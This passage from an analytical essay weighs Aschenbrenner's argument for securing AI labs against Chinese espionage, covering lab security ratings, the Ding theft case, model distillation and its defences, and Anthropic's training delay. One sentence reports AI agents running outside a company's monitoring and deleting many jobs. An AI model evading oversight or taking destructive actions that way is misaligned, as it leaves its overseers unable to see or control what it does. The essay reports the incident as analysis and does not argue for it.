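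Aschenbrenner replied that even a lead of six months or a year would matter once an intelligence explosion had begun. This is a good argument if America's lead lasts until then, but the earlier secrecy will have gained it little if Chinese labs catch up first.

Much therefore depends on when AGI arrives. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner had not shown that AGI would arrive by 2027, and that false urgency could lead governments to nationalize labs or restrict foreign researchers, damaging the collaboration needed to make AI safe. An extra decade would allow more safety research and more time to build trust between countries.

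Much of Kannegieter's technical case is out of date. Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason, citing their failures at abstract puzzles and arithmetic with long numbers. Less than a year later, as Thiergart noted, someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux operating system, and models have improved greatly since. Kannegieter's warning about policy remains more convincing. Basic security is worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, but shutting out foreign researchers would do lasting harm if AGI came late. Mowshowitz, who worries about spies, also opposes banning foreigners from the labs.

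Ritwik Gupta objects to secrecy altogether. In a reply that Mowshowitz summarizes, Gupta argues that innovation happens in the open, so America should keep sharing its methods and models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz agrees that openness speeds up development but cannot see how it would help America beat China, which could copy everything. Gupta's approach could work if American labs gained more from shared research than Chinese labs did, perhaps because they had more chips, but it would not keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

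### Four questions behind the disagreement

Most of these disputes are about how vulnerable the labs are to espionage, whether China needs to steal secrets to keep up, whether the government would protect those secrets better than companies do, and whether anyone would use a protected lead to work on safety.

Supporters and critics disagree less than they seem to about how exposed the labs are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale, far from SL5. The harder question is whether China already has the labs' secrets, as Andreessen assumes, or whether there is still a lead to protect.

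Opinions differ much more about whether China needs to steal. A commentator who writes as Ate-a-Pi, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought in 2024 that China was only 15 months behind and would not dare to try very hard to steal American secrets. Mowshowitz gave only even odds that any country would become a serious rival unless America chose to stop for years. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be within reach if America and its allies stop China from evading chip controls and from distilling American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies have also accused Chinese companies of distillation. Distillation uses one model's answers to train another, so guarded data centers and vetted employees would not stop it. A lockdown of weights and secrets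 would therefore slow China less if it depends heavily on distillation.

Patel saw no reason to assume that a nationalized project would be secure, and noted that it could have rogue employees too. Aschenbrenner answered that the government has decades of experience with nuclear weapons and takes such threats seriously. Patel worried more about power. He did not trust a president with superintelligence any more than he trusted a chief executive with it, and he thought nationalization would be impossible to reverse. Aschenbrenner had more faith in Congress, the courts and the constitution than in a company's board.

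Aschenbrenner and Patel were closer on practical proposals than their disagreement suggests. Patel would accept government involvement in security, and a requirement to consult the White House before large training runs, as long as several companies kept competing. This would avoid concentrating power in one project, but it would leave several labs to protect and keep the commercial race going.

Mowshowitz guessed that the chance of learning to control superintelligence was about 40% with several years to spare and about 10% with little time. By these rough estimates, a long lead could be very valuable even to a pessimist. But America would have to stop and use that lead for safety, and Aschenbrenner expects it to make that decision in a "fog of war", with unclear evidence and advice from AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Mowshowitz gave only a 30% chance that America would be careful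 enough, compared with China, to count as plausibly responsible. If he is right, America might well protect its lead and then race ahead anyway.

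## The evidence on lab security, theft and China's progress

Since 2024, when Aschenbrenner had to rely largely on Google's description of its own controls, outsiders have learned a lot about the labs' security but far less about what China has stolen.

### How exposed the labs are

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

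Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, since an outside reviewer can miss protections that a lab keeps quiet about, and can miss weaknesses too. But Anthropic concedes the main point in its own risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the report, Anthropic designed its weight protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can stop such attackers.

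This rules out SL5, though Anthropic may still be able to stop a simpler state operation. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company as part of a bug-hunting program, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) and Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

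The labs have improved their security. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most of them were finishing SL2, so they have climbed at most one level in the about year and a half since then. At that pace, two more levels would take until early 2030, and the upper levels are much harder to reach. Anthropic now limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to weights, which resembles what Aschenbrenner asked for. It lists ten such controls but has blacked out the caveats on six, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

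Attackers have improved as well. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty targets, including large technology companies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect as it rents computing from more suppliers, some with weaker security than others.

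Rosen's remedies are similar to Aschenbrenner's. She wants the labs to isolate systems from outside networks, check their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of better models, which helps explain why the labs have not taken them further.

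The labs also have more to lose than Aschenbrenner described. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government communications. Unlike model weights or a training method, such a discovery would be useful to a spy who couldn't train or run a large model, so a shortage of chips would offer little protection.

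### What spies have taken

The best-documented theft is the one Aschenbrenner cited in 2024. That March, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding did this for about a year from May 2022 without Google noticing, while working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

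The case supports Aschenbrenner's view that one employee can steal a great deal, even at a company with better security than most. It is weaker evidence of the theft he feared most. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, which would help someone build a data center, but they did not include the weights of a leading model. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing to benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government ordered the theft, and Ding had a start-up to promote.

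American officials describe a wider campaign but give few public details. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Anthropic's (2026) statement on open-weight models quotes Vice President JD Vance's 2025 warning that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for military and intelligence purposes. Vance's phrase could cover anything from chip designs to finished models.

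There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a lab may not notice a theft. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. The key had worked for about two weeks on Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights. In another incident, AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Neither incident involved a spy, and a competent spy would be harder to detect.

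### Copying a model through its answers

Much of what American officials now accuse China of taking can be obtained through distillation, without a break-in. Distillation requires only a model's answers, which a lab sends out whenever it serves a customer, however well it guards the weights.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" copying of AI models and named six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Two days later Anthropic published a threat report that, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the labs accused of copying Anthropic's models. Anthropic competes with both companies and so has an interest in accusing them, but it is also in the best position to see who has been querying its models.

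Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible for the industry as a whole, because a company still needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own before it can learn much from another model's answers.

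Labs can make distillation harder. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in risky abilities such as coding or hacking. To reduce that improvement, it shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defenses by training models on the altered transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust".

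A lab can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, since nobody can distill a model they cannot query. But Anthropic expects that closing off distillation will make stealing weights more attractive. This is a good argument for Aschenbrenner's lockdown, even though weight security may do little against distillation, which is how Chinese companies copy American models now.

### How reasoning models reached China

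Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs' next breakthrough would be a way around the shortage of training text, and that a rival without it would be stuck. Reasoning models are the best test of this so far. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it by trial and error and kept the details of the method and the model's raw reasoning secret. A little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and published its weights and an account of the method.

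DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple training method. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program checks which ones are right. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to the better solutions. In an early version, this method alone raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

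DeepSeek did not need to steal that idea from o1. Its own paper, *DeepSeekMath*, had described the core training technique in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Other groups also got the method working quickly. Moonshot published a similar approach in the same week as R1, and within days Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a very small model for about $30, in a project called TinyZero.

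OpenAI did help its rivals, though. In its announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it disclosed that the model had learned through large-scale trial and error and did better with more training and more time to reason. Chinese labs therefore knew that the approach was worth a lot of computing. Distillation may have helped too. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of it. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages it used contained some. Since OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning through the public service.

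Independent work, encouraged by what OpenAI published, is therefore the best explanation. This fits Patel's view that the next step may be obvious to everyone in the field. Aschenbrenner's one good reply is that OpenAI's real lead may have been 14 months, the time between Reuters's November 2023 report on an earlier stage of OpenAI's project, called Q*, and the release of R1. That lead shrank quickly once OpenAI had a product to sell, and better security would not have prevented this unless the company had also kept o1 off the market.

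### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lead formula, which assumes that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, gives the following results for these gaps.

| Lead | Equivalent advantage in computing |
|---|---|
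| 4 months (narrowest gap) | 1.5 times |
| 7 months (average gap) | 2 times |
| 14 months (widest gap) | 3.8 times |
| 24 months (Aschenbrenner's estimate with a lockdown) | 10 times |

Even the average probably overstates the lead in methods, because the formula covers only methods and a gap between finished models also reflects chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that computing and methods each improve about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold together, so a seven-month gap between models corresponds to a factor of about 3.8. If export controls leave Chinese labs with a third of the computing, as he suggests they might, chips explain a factor of three. That leaves a factor of 1.3, or a lead in methods of about two and a half months, so by this calculation chips matter considerably more than secrets.

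The calculation is rough and does not show how large the gap would be without espionage. Years of theft and distillation could have cut a two-year lead to seven months, or American labs could equally never have led by more than that. Reasoning models suggest the second possibility, but they are a single case. The gap may also have narrowed since January. In August 2026 ai.rud.is rated the Chinese model GLM 5.3 as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, then about two months old, but gave no test results.

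### Did the prediction come true?

Aschenbrenner expected key AGI breakthroughs to leak to the CCP by June 2026. There is no public evidence that this happened. The files Ding took from Google concerned infrastructure, and he took them before Aschenbrenner made the prediction. Distillation copies a model's behavior but does not reveal how the lab trained it. China does have the reasoning method, but DeepSeek most likely developed it through its own research.

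The prediction is therefore unproven, and may remain so because the labs and agencies that would know have reasons to keep quiet. Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the most important new method of the period, but the available evidence suggests he was wrong to think China would need to steal it.

### Can the government keep secrets better?

The CIA once lost secrets much like those an AI lab has to protect. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied many of the agency's hacking tools and passed them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them the next year. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes; the upper figure is enough to hold the weights of a large model. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The task force thought the CIA might still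 have been unaware of the loss if a hostile state had taken the files and not published them.

The task force blamed a unit for putting the building of cyberweapons ahead of securing its own systems. Aschenbrenner makes nearly the same complaint about the labs, so the problem can arise even when the people in charge hold security clearances. Soviet spies stole the bomb design even from the Manhattan Project, the source of his graphite story. The public hears mostly about the government's failures, and some of its secrets have probably stayed safe for decades. But the record does not support the idea that moving AGI research into a government project would by itself make it secure.

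The government's power to jail spies led to Ding's conviction, but the files had been taken long before then. Rosen thinks the labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs should "be required to do a lot more". Both proposals would leave the research with the companies.

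Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the labs are already recruiting from American intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit insiders, the kind of threat Anthropic says it cannot yet handle, but they cannot bring the government's legal powers with them.

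### What the labs do with their lead

A lead is useful for safety only if whoever holds it is willing to slow down. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's revised safety policy by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped this promise and turned SL4 from its own commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but argued that it might fall behind if it alone adopted some of the stricter ones. Aschenbrenner foresaw this problem when he warned that competition would push every lab to race ahead.

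Anthropic has since slowed down a little anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended). EconoTimes reports that training will start in January 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

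Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a leading lab will give up some time for safety without an incident forcing it to. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the practical effect is probably much smaller because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

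Amodei also proposed a law that would make every leading American lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the law would apply to all of them, it would remove much of their fear of losing to a domestic rival, but not of losing to China. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough for America to take an extra six months to make sure that superintelligence was under control, which would use up all but one month of a seven-month lead.
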